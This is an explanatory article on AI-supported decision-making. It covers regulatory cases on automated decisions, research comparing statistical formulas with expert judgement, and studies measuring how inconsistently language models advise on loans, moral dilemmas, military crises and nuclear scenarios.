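# Automation and rationality in AI-supported decisions, and the risk of over-relying on algorithmic recommendations and scenarios

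## What does it mean for an AI system to support or make a decision?

An AI system supports a decision when it informs or advises the person who formally makes it. For example, radiologists read scans on which software has marked suspicious areas, judges see a risk score beside a defendant's file, and military staff compare courses of action that a model has drafted. An automated decision, by contrast, takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a website that answers a loan application with an immediate yes or no. Neither practice requires advanced technology, and the ICO notes in its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026), that even quite simple systems can make automated decisions.

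Organisations adopt AI systems to make decisions faster and, they hope, more consistently and rationally. The main worry is that people follow the systems' recommendations when those recommendations are wrong. Both the hope and the worry are hard to assess when "decision", "rational" and "reliance" each have several meanings.

### One loan application, four functions

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan to replace her car. People or software must do four kinds of work before she gets an answer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out these four kinds in a framework to help engineers decide what to automate and how far.

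1. Information acquisition. A clerk can ask for payslips and telephone the employer, or software can pull the applicant's account history and her record at a credit agency.
2. Information analysis. An experienced officer can form an impression of the file, or a model can turn it into a number, say a 12% chance that she will default.
3. Decision and action selection. The officer can weigh the case and choose, or a rule can select "refuse" for every applicant above a 10% risk.
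4. Action implementation. A clerk can write the letter and transfer the money, or the system can do both.

Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a bank can choose the level of automation for each one separately. One lender might automate gathering and scoring but leave the choice to its staff, while another might automate everything up to the payment.

Parasuraman and colleagues' primary criteria for choosing between such designs were their effects on human performance. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of errors were secondary. They ranked the criteria this way because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A loan officer who used to interview applicants and now checks a screen has a different job and can make different mistakes.

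In principle, software supports a decision if the officer performs the third function, choosing, and automates the decision if the software chooses. But earlier steps can leave her with very little choice.

### When a score or a ranking settles the outcome

Suppose 200 applications arrive in a week, the officer has time to read 20, and software sorts them by score. She reads the top 20, approves 15 and signs 185 refusals. The ranking determined 180 of those refusals, although she signed them all. If the software misreads an applicant's income and ranks him 150th, she will not notice, because she never opens his file.

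The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a very similar case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

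European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU held that a score, which belongs to the second of the four functions, can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the protection, because the agency would not owe the applicant an explanation if it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the score was produced.

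The ruling relies on the referring German court's factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The CJEU took that finding as given. A bank whose officers regularly lend to applicants with poor scores could fairly argue that the reasoning does not apply to it.

*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, describes how employers use automated hiring tools. The ICO engaged with over 30 employers, according to *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* by the law firm A&O Shearman. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, since a manager looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the lower scorers at all. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review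 everyone, but in practice he reads the greens, opens some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

The ICO concludes that the decision is solely automated for the red candidates, while the green candidate in the same hiring round gets decision support. Whether the software makes or supports a decision therefore depends on the individual case and cannot be determined from a description of the software alone. The ICO does not estimate how often managers approve rejections without real scrutiny. Its findings come from the employers it engaged with, so they show that this happens but are little guide to how common it is across the economy. The ICO does cite a survey of 1,000 UK-based recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely. That figure covers employers who leave rejections to the software,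 not managers who approve them on the basis of a low score with little scrutiny.

In human review, a person checks a system's output before it takes effect and has the power to change it. To judge whether the check is real, the ICO asks whether the person can influence the decision at that point and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The specialists who configured the model do not meet this test, because they finished their work long before the candidate applied.

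### Predictions, recommendations and scenarios

How much of a decision a system leaves to the person also depends on what the system outputs. For the woman who wants a car, it could produce at least three quite different outputs.

A prediction, such as the 12% risk of default, is a claim about what is or will be the case, and it does not by itself determine what to do. Let *p* be the probability of default, *G* the bank's gain if the borrower repays and *L* its loss if she does not. A bank that cares only about expected profit should lend when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, that is, when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of €1,000 and a loss of €6,000, the threshold is about 14% and the bank should lend. With a loss of €8,000, the threshold falls to about 11% and the bank should refuse, although the predicted risk is still 12%. The ICO makes the same distinction in its hospital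 example, where estimating how urgent a patient's condition is counts as profiling, and becomes automated decision-making when the hospital uses the estimate to triage patients without meaningful human involvement.

A recommendation names an action, such as "refuse". Somebody has already set the threshold for that action, and in doing so has judged which gains and losses matter. The officer can accept or reject the advice, but to reject it for a good reason she has to work out how somebody else weighed those gains and losses, which she may not be able to see. For example, the bank may have set its 10% limit when recovering bad debts was more expensive, but the recommendation would not show this.

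An algorithmic scenario is a model-generated account of how a situation could develop, or a set of options with their consequences, that people use to plan or choose. A language model might write that the applicant keeps her job and repays in four years, that her employer cuts her hours and she falls behind in the second winter, or that the bank offers €6,000 and she buys an older car. The loan officer still has to judge how likely each path is and which to prepare for. She also has to look for missing options, which is harder because she may never think of one the model did not list, such as a loan with a guarantor, even if it would have suited everyone.

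The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between forecasting and scenario planning. Forecasting predicts events or trends from past and present data, whereas scenario planning develops plausible futures and examines how risks would arise in them. Calling a future plausible is a much weaker claim than calling it probable, and the claim isn't proved wrong if that future never arrives. People who plan with scenarios therefore have less to check them against than forecasters, who can learn from events that their percentages were badly off.

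### What "rational" can mean

A vendor who promises more rational lending could be promising any of several things.

A decision-maker is coherent if they give the same case the same answer and their preferences do not conflict. An officer who approves a file on Monday and refuses an identical one on Thursday is incoherent, and so is a bank that ranks applicant A above B, B above C and C above A. Unwanted variation between judgements of the same case is called noise. A fixed formula removes noise because the same inputs always give the same score. The ICO counts this among the benefits of automation, but warns that predictions about people always have a margin of error and that errors in an automated process can quickly affect large numbers of people. For example, a formula that treats every self-employed applicant as unemployed is consistent but misclassifies all of them.

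Another is accuracy, the agreement of a judgement with what is or turns out to be true. This is simple to check for a yes-or-no judgement, but checking a probability takes many cases. If the woman with the 12% risk defaults, that doesn't show the figure was wrong. The figure is accurate if, among a large number of applicants with that score, about 12 in 100 default. As the CJEU explains in its account of SCHUFA's method, credit scoring assumes that a person will behave like others who share her characteristics, which can hold well for the group but badly for her.

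Philosophers use the term "instrumental rationality" for choosing good means to a given end, as in the profit calculation above. A bank with excellent predictions can still choose badly, for instance by applying a threshold that made sense at last decade's interest rates. It can also do reasonably well with mediocre predictions if its threshold allows for their weakness.

Consistency, accuracy and efficiency do not establish whether a goal is right. Imagine a lender that earns most of its money from late fees and trains a model to find customers who will pay late but not default. The model may be consistent, accurate and an efficient means to what the lender wants. Improving it would not settle whether the lender should want that, because the answer depends on borrowers' interests and the purpose of credit. The same is true of less extreme choices, such as whether a public bank should maximise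 its returns or lend in poor districts at a small loss.

### Following advice well and badly

Reliance is a behaviour, what a person does with the advice, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments, that a person can have one without the other. A loan officer may distrust the software and follow it anyway because he has no time to do otherwise.

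Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. For example, a loan officer might follow the software's recommendation to refuse an applicant who would have repaid. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right, as when an officer who dislikes computers turns down a sound applicant despite the software's recommendation to lend.

Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. Bengio and colleagues define it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. If the score treats the applicant as unemployed and the officer goes with it even though last month's payslip is in the file, that looks like automation bias. If nothing in the file contradicted the score, he still over-relied on it, but he had no contradictory information to discount.

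The resulting errors take two forms, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have found both kinds in aviation and in monitoring tasks. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the officer refuses a loan because of an alert about a debt that belongs to another person with the applicant's name. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officer misses a forged bank statement because the fraud software raised no alert and he no longer adds up the columns himself.

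It might seem that one could detect over-reliance by counting how often people agree with a system. The count does not work. Take 100 applications on which the software is right 95 times. Officer A accepts the 95 correct recommendations and rejects the 5 wrong ones. Officer B accepts all 5 wrong ones and, for reasons of his own, rejects 5 of the correct ones. Both agree with the software 95% of the time. A never over-relied on it, and B did so at every opportunity. In general, if *a* is the share of advice that is correct, *u* the rate at which a person rejects correct advice and *o* the rate at which he accepts wrong advice, then

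agreement = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*.

When a system is very accurate, the second term is tiny whatever the person does, so careful and careless officers should both show high agreement. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the cases where the advice was wrong.

Even then, the officer might have made the same mistake without any software. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations of a person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, and compare three ways of labelling them. One labels the combinations by whether the system's influence helped or harmed the final decision. The other two, shown here, differ in whether the label depends on the first answer.

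| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Label from advice and final answer | Label when the first answer counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
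| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate | none |

The simpler labels match the definitions above. They give the first and fifth rows the same label, though only the fifth describes a person who started with the right answer and abandoned it. The stricter labels leave out all cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because those cases can't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

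The stricter method requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments had them do so. Twenty of the 22 also recruited mostly lay people or crowd workers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to professionals. Outside the laboratory, the data are usually poorer. If an officer opens a file with the score already on the screen, there is no record of what he would have thought without it, and a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

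## Do statistical models judge better and more consistently than people?

When a statistical formula and an expert predict the same outcomes from the same information, the formula is usually at least as accurate and often more so. Psychologists have tested this for about a century by comparing both sets of predictions with recorded outcomes, such as those of paroled prisoners. The results are the strongest argument for automating judgement, although they cover a narrower range of decisions than people often suppose.

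### From parole tables to meta-analysis

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break their parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes his method. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as whether a man had held a job before, gave one point for each favourable factor and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

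Burgess also compared his points tally with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the tally. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the tally. The tally therefore roughly matched whichever psychiatrist did better on each type of forecast. It also gave an answer for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

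The psychologist Paul Meehl collected this study and about a dozen others in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared experts with formulas only on questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a patient will attempt suicide, and only when both received the same information. That information could include a clinician's impressions if someone had recorded them in a form the formula could use. Meehl was therefore comparing two ways of combining information, and he left open who should gather it. He found that formulas were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better.

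The formulas did not have to be sophisticated. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested deliberately crude ones. A normal regression uses past cases to calculate how much weight each factor should get. Dawes instead put all the factors on a common scale, made sure each one pointed in the right direction (higher grades count in favour, for example), and gave them equal or even random weights. He also fitted a formula to each judge's past predictions and used it in the judge's place.

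The table shows the results of four comparisons that used real people's outcomes. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means the predictions are no guide and 1 means they track the outcomes perfectly.

| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients, by 29 psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
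| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, by 80 students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, by 41 students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students at Oregon, by the admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

The models of the judges did better than the judges themselves. The models used no information that the judges lacked, but they applied the judges' own policy the same way every time. Models with random weights did about as well or better, provided each factor counted in the right direction, so the judges' particular weights contributed little. Dawes explains that small changes in weights hardly alter a ranking. For two unrelated factors *X* and *Y*, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of .80.

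Equal weights even beat regression in three of the four rows. Regression needs plenty of data, and Dawes puts the minimum at 15 to 20 cases per factor. The grades study had too few cases, with 90 students for 10 factors. Regression was clearly best in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The committee's .19 comes from only 23 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year. All 23 had also been admitted, so the committee had already screened out the applicants it thought worst. Ratings that barely differ can't correlate strongly with anything, however good the committee's judgment was. The first three rows don't have this problem, because their judges had no part in selecting the people they assessed.

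A dean responded to the admissions correlations, roughly .4 for a formula and .2 for the committee, by saying that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a correlation of .4 accounts for 16% of the variation between students and .2 for only 4%, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. A university has to choose students somehow, and the formula, though weak, is the better method. But an applicant it rejects may well have turned out excellent.

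Dawes still saw a role for experts, because they can know which features matter even when they combine them poorly. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did.

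In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled the research on health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. In most of the remaining studies, the two performed about equally. Recht also reports a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two performed about equally in 38%.

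A hospital that replaces its clinicians' forecasts with a good formula should expect accuracy to improve modestly or stay the same, and only occasionally to fall. Because a formula costs almost nothing to run, even equal accuracy is a reason to use it.

### How much consistency is worth

The models of the judges beat the judges because they removed noise. A short derivation shows how much that is worth. Suppose several people judge the same case. Call the true value *T*, each judgement *x* and the average of the judgements *m*. Each person's error has two parts:

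*x* − *T* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *T*).

The first part is how far this person is from the group's average, and the second is how far the average is from the truth. Squaring both sides gives

(*x* − *T*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *T*) + (*m* − *T*)².

Now average over everyone. The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. If bias means *m* − *T* and noise means the standard deviation of the judgements, then

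mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose five insurance assessors estimate the repair cost of a damaged workshop, and the true cost is €100,000. Their estimates, in thousands of euros, are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 130. The average is 102, so bias² is 4. The squared distances from 102 are 484, 144, 4, 64 and 784, which average 296. The mean squared error is therefore 300, of which 296 is noise.

A formula that always gives 90 has no noise, so its error is its bias squared, 100. It is always wrong, but on average it is more accurate than an assessor picked at random. A formula that always gives 80 is just as consistent, but its error of 400 is larger than the assessors'. In this example, a perfectly consistent formula does better than the assessors only if it is off by less than about 17, the square root of their error of 300.

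The insurer could also average the estimates of all five assessors, which gives an error of 4, far lower than either formula's. Averaging removes noise without any software, but it costs five salaries and can't remove a bias that the assessors share, such as one from training on the same outdated price list.

The formula for squared error also helps explain why experts lose Meehl's comparisons. Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers keep score. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 12 of them will default. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, and to average these penalties. If *q* is the share who default and a forecaster gives everyone the probability *p*, the average penalty is

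*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best answer is 12% for every borrower, with a penalty of 0.1056. A loan officer who tries to treat borrowers as individuals, giving half of them 2% and the other half 22% without being able to tell who will default, only adds noise and raises the penalty to 0.1156.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score on a fixed set of data, the best method has to be a statistical one. A particular formula can still do worse than an experienced officer, because nobody knows *q* in advance and the formula may estimate it from too few cases or from the wrong ones. The argument also doesn't apply if the officer knows something about an applicant that isn't in the file.

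### Bail in New York City

Judges in criminal courts are noisy too. Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge varies from day to day. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), he and his colleagues examined in detail how judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. They chose this decision because it depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released, and because judges make it millions of times a year.

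The researchers used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their model combined many small decision trees and predicted risk from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was missed court dates, although the researchers also looked at new offences.

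In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues replaced the judges' ranking of defendants with the model's. This change could reduce crime, which here mainly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Violent crime fell as well, and a court could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

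The data contain no outcomes for the people the judges jailed, just as a bank's data contain no outcomes for the loans it refused. The judges may also have had good reasons for jailing these people that the files do not show.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The model then selects 10 of those 90 to jail. If 8 of the 10 missed court, 10 misses remain among the 80 people still released. The model would jail as many people as the strict judge, with 5 fewer missed appearances. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the lenient judge released all 90 people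 the model chose from.

This method can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. It can't show what would happen if a court released someone whom every judge would jail. The largest simulated gains require such releases, so the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar files. If judges notice things in the courtroom that make a defendant riskier than his file suggests, these estimates are too favourable to the model. The comparison between lenient and strict judges makes it unlikely that this error explains the whole gain, but the figures of 24.7% and 41.9% are less certain than the finding that judges often rank defendants badly.

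The simulation also replaces judges' decisions with the model's. In practice, judges can ignore risk scores, so a court that only shows them the scores may get much less than the simulated benefit.

The researchers could test the model in this way only because the judges were inconsistent with each other. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, which presents a formal model of how algorithms learn from human hiring decisions, argues that inconsistency can also help in training. If every recruiter always rejects graduates of a certain college, the data contain nothing about how they would have performed. If recruiters are erratic, some of these graduates get jobs, and an algorithm can learn from their records that the prejudice was wrong. The paper's model implies that algorithms trained like this will usually reduce bias without eliminating it. It also suggests that an organisation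 that lets one formula make every decision loses the variation that could have shown the formula was wrong.

Other risk tools have a much poorer record. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables that its maker does not disclose. According to *Psychological AI*, an article on using human psychology to design algorithms, COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The article recommends simpler models that keep a few good variables and round their weights, giving up precision to predict better. This fits Dawes's results with equal weights, and it means a court can't infer accuracy from the number of variables.

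### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

None of these comparisons tests whether the predicted outcome is a good measure of what the organisation wants. If it is a poor measure, a model can predict it very well and still lead to bad decisions.

Arrests are a common stand-in for crime. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people on release, and 200 in each commit an offence. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 100 of its offenders, but arrest only 50 in the second. A model trained on arrests will put the risk at 10% in the first district and 5% in the second. These figures predict arrests correctly, but they understate the true offending rate, which is 20% in both districts, and make people in the first look twice as dangerous. Checking the model against more arrest records would not reveal the error.

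Missed court dates have a similar weakness, because the records don't distinguish between defendants who flee the state and those who miss a bus. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts, such as violence in particular or racial inequality. A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim. They therefore examined violent crime and racial disparities separately, but researchers can check only the aims that someone has thought of and measured.

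Dawes faced a milder form of this objection. Critics said that grades and diagnoses were short-term, superficial outcomes, and that experts might be better at predicting what really matters. He replied that they had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. This is a good reply to the claim that experts predict long-term outcomes more accurately, but it does not settle whether a university should choose the students who will get the best grades.

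With an explicit formula, people at least have to say what they want. In 1974 the Denver police proposed to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one that was more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The aims were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally.

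According to Dawes, the resulting bullet had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to injure, and the city council and all the other parties accepted it. The weights mattered little. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The benefit came mostly from stating the aims. The evidence for the bullet was the experts' ratings rather than records of shootings.

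### When the world changes

Relying on a formula means assuming that new cases will resemble the old ones. In the insurance example, if building costs rise and the true repair cost goes from 100 to 120, the formula that always gives 90 now has an error of 900. Assessors who notice the new prices and raise every estimate by 20 still have an error of 300. The formula's error was a third of the assessors' before the change and is now three times as large, but its output is still 90, so nothing in the output shows that it has become less accurate.

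Recht considers this the most worrying practical weakness of statistical prediction. Technology companies retrain their models constantly because the predictions become less accurate over time. Medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years. An organisation that buys a model because of its test results therefore has evidence only of how well it worked during the test period, and has to keep measuring its performance.

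When conditions change, people do better than a formula only if they see the change and know roughly what it implies, as the assessors above did. An assessor who last looked at a price list ten years ago is as outdated as the formula. Recht notes that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the statistician has a basis for judging them.

### The broken leg, and how often people think they see one

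Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting a person overrule a formula. Suppose records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The formula still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who has seen the plaster cast knows that the chance is much lower.

Adding a variable for broken legs would hardly help. Few professors break a leg in any year, so the data would contain too few cases to estimate the effect. Thousands of other rare events could also keep a man at home. A person can recognise that such an event matters the first time it happens, because she understands, for example, why a broken leg would stop someone from walking to a cinema.

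However, people also overrule the formula for reasons much weaker than a broken leg. Suppose Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays. The formula always predicts that he will go, so it is right 90 times. A colleague who overrules it only on the two Fridays when he is in plaster is right 92 times. But if she also overrules it when he looks tired or mentions a deadline, she might make ten exceptions in all, with Glotz staying at home on only three of them. She then gains three correct predictions and loses seven, which leaves her with 86, four fewer than the formula.

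Meehl answered that somebody should record how often a clinician is right when claiming that a case is different, and ignore such claims if the clinician does worse than the formula. In the example above, an exception is justified only if Glotz stays at home on more than half of such Fridays.

The evidence suggests that many people would fail this test. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists in the first row of the table did better than equal weights, and none did better than the regression. In one study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of the time on average. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities was right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. Dawes may have chosen that ratio after seeing the results, which would overstate its accuracy, but he also cites regression models that were about 78% accurate on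 new cases.

None of these experts saw a formula's answer before giving their own, so the studies measure how well people judge unaided, not how well they decide when to override a formula. Someone who is less accurate than the formula on average could still be right in the few cases where she feels sure. But she needs evidence of that, and Dawes gives two reasons why her memory isn't a reliable source. People easily recall striking cases in which the formula was wrong, such as a student with a modest test score who earned a doctorate. Some predictions also make themselves come true. A waiter who expects a table to tip badly gives it worse service, gets a small tip and concludes that he is a good judge of customers.

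Organisations overrule formulas in a similar way. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model to select students, and all of them used it only for a first screening and made the final choice by personal judgement. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using the formula that had outperformed clinicians at telling psychosis from neurosis, because it made obvious errors. Its correlation with the eventual diagnosis was well below 1, but the clinicians made more errors, and nobody had set theirs out in a form that was as easy to check. Dawes recommended that clinicians write down predictions about their own patients before they know the outcome, so that they can recall their failures as readily as their successes.

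## Do language models give consistent advice?

A language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same case, unlike a fixed formula. The answer can change between runs, with the wording of the question, or when the supplier replaces the model. An organisation that adopts a language model to reduce noise therefore can't rely on the evidence about formulas.

### Where the variation comes from

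A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. Lower settings favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

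Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "refuse" 30% for a loan. If five officers ask it the same question, the chance that they all get the same answer is 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵, or about 17%.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but the answer still depends on the exact wording of the question. A language model calculates its probabilities from everything in the prompt, including the phrasing, whereas a credit formula uses only set fields such as income and debt. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in English, turning questions with answers A and B into yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent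 to B, the "no" option, by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

A new model can also give different advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that researchers put two classic dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. In one, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time, and most of its other answers avoided a clear yes or no. The other model, o1-mini, advised pulling it 99.2% of the time. In the second dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o never said yes and said no 89% of the time, while o1-mini split between yes (40.1%), no (19.4%) and refusing to answer (33.1%). Each model was fairly consistent on one dilemma and erratic on the other, so a model's consistency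 on one question is weak evidence that it will be consistent on the next.

### Free-text advice in a military crisis

People often want a paragraph of advice from a language model, and variation is harder to measure in paragraphs than in yes-or-no answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise an American president on a fictional confrontation with China in the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, compared every pair, and repeated the exercise 20 times for each model.

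The researchers' score measures how far two texts differ in meaning. Software matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and subtracts the overall similarity from 1. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. To calibrate the score, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering words and sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as differences in meaning, and found such differences in all five models.

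One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73. One answer recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more personnel for now. The other recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission for crews to use flares and sound cannons. A president would act differently depending on which answer they read. However, both start with diplomacy, and a government could carry out much of both. The score shows that the advice differs, but not that it conflicts.

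The researchers also set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt in 20 equivalent ways. The answers varied much less than at temperature 1, but for most models they varied about as much as answers to an identical prompt at temperature 0.2. A military staff that turns the randomness off can still get different advice when two officers describe the same crisis in their own words. Four of the five models came from OpenAI, and all five date from 2023 or 2024.

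### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. It uses fixed options, which make answers easy to compare. The team works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which develops data and tests for AI models. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models could still shape the options those humans see.

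Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios, drawing on research about past crises. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons (proliferation) and stopping another state from acquiring them (non-proliferation). In an escalation scenario, the model chooses whether to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force.

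Each scenario has a blank for the state that must decide. The researchers filled it with different countries and added sentences that raise the pressure, turning the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times at temperature 1, giving 380,560 responses. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on every run.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts. The table shows how far the models differed.

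| Model | Escalation: all five runs agree | Escalation: some runs nuclear, others not | Arms control: all five agree | Non-proliferation: all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% | 48% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 86% | 67% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% | 66% |
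| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| All models | 43% | 24% | 65% | 63% |

All five runs agreed on 43% of prompts, which is consistent with the models strongly favouring one answer to each prompt. If every prompt had a favourite answer that came up 85% of the time, all five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts. In practice, the models probably give the same answer almost every time on some prompts and split almost evenly on others. At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of escalation prompts, and all five stayed within the same broad tier (no escalation, conventional or nuclear) on 53%. But on 11%, a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

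The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these were threats, since every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer in another run. An adviser who asked DeepSeek once and got a nuclear threat would often have got a milder answer by asking again.

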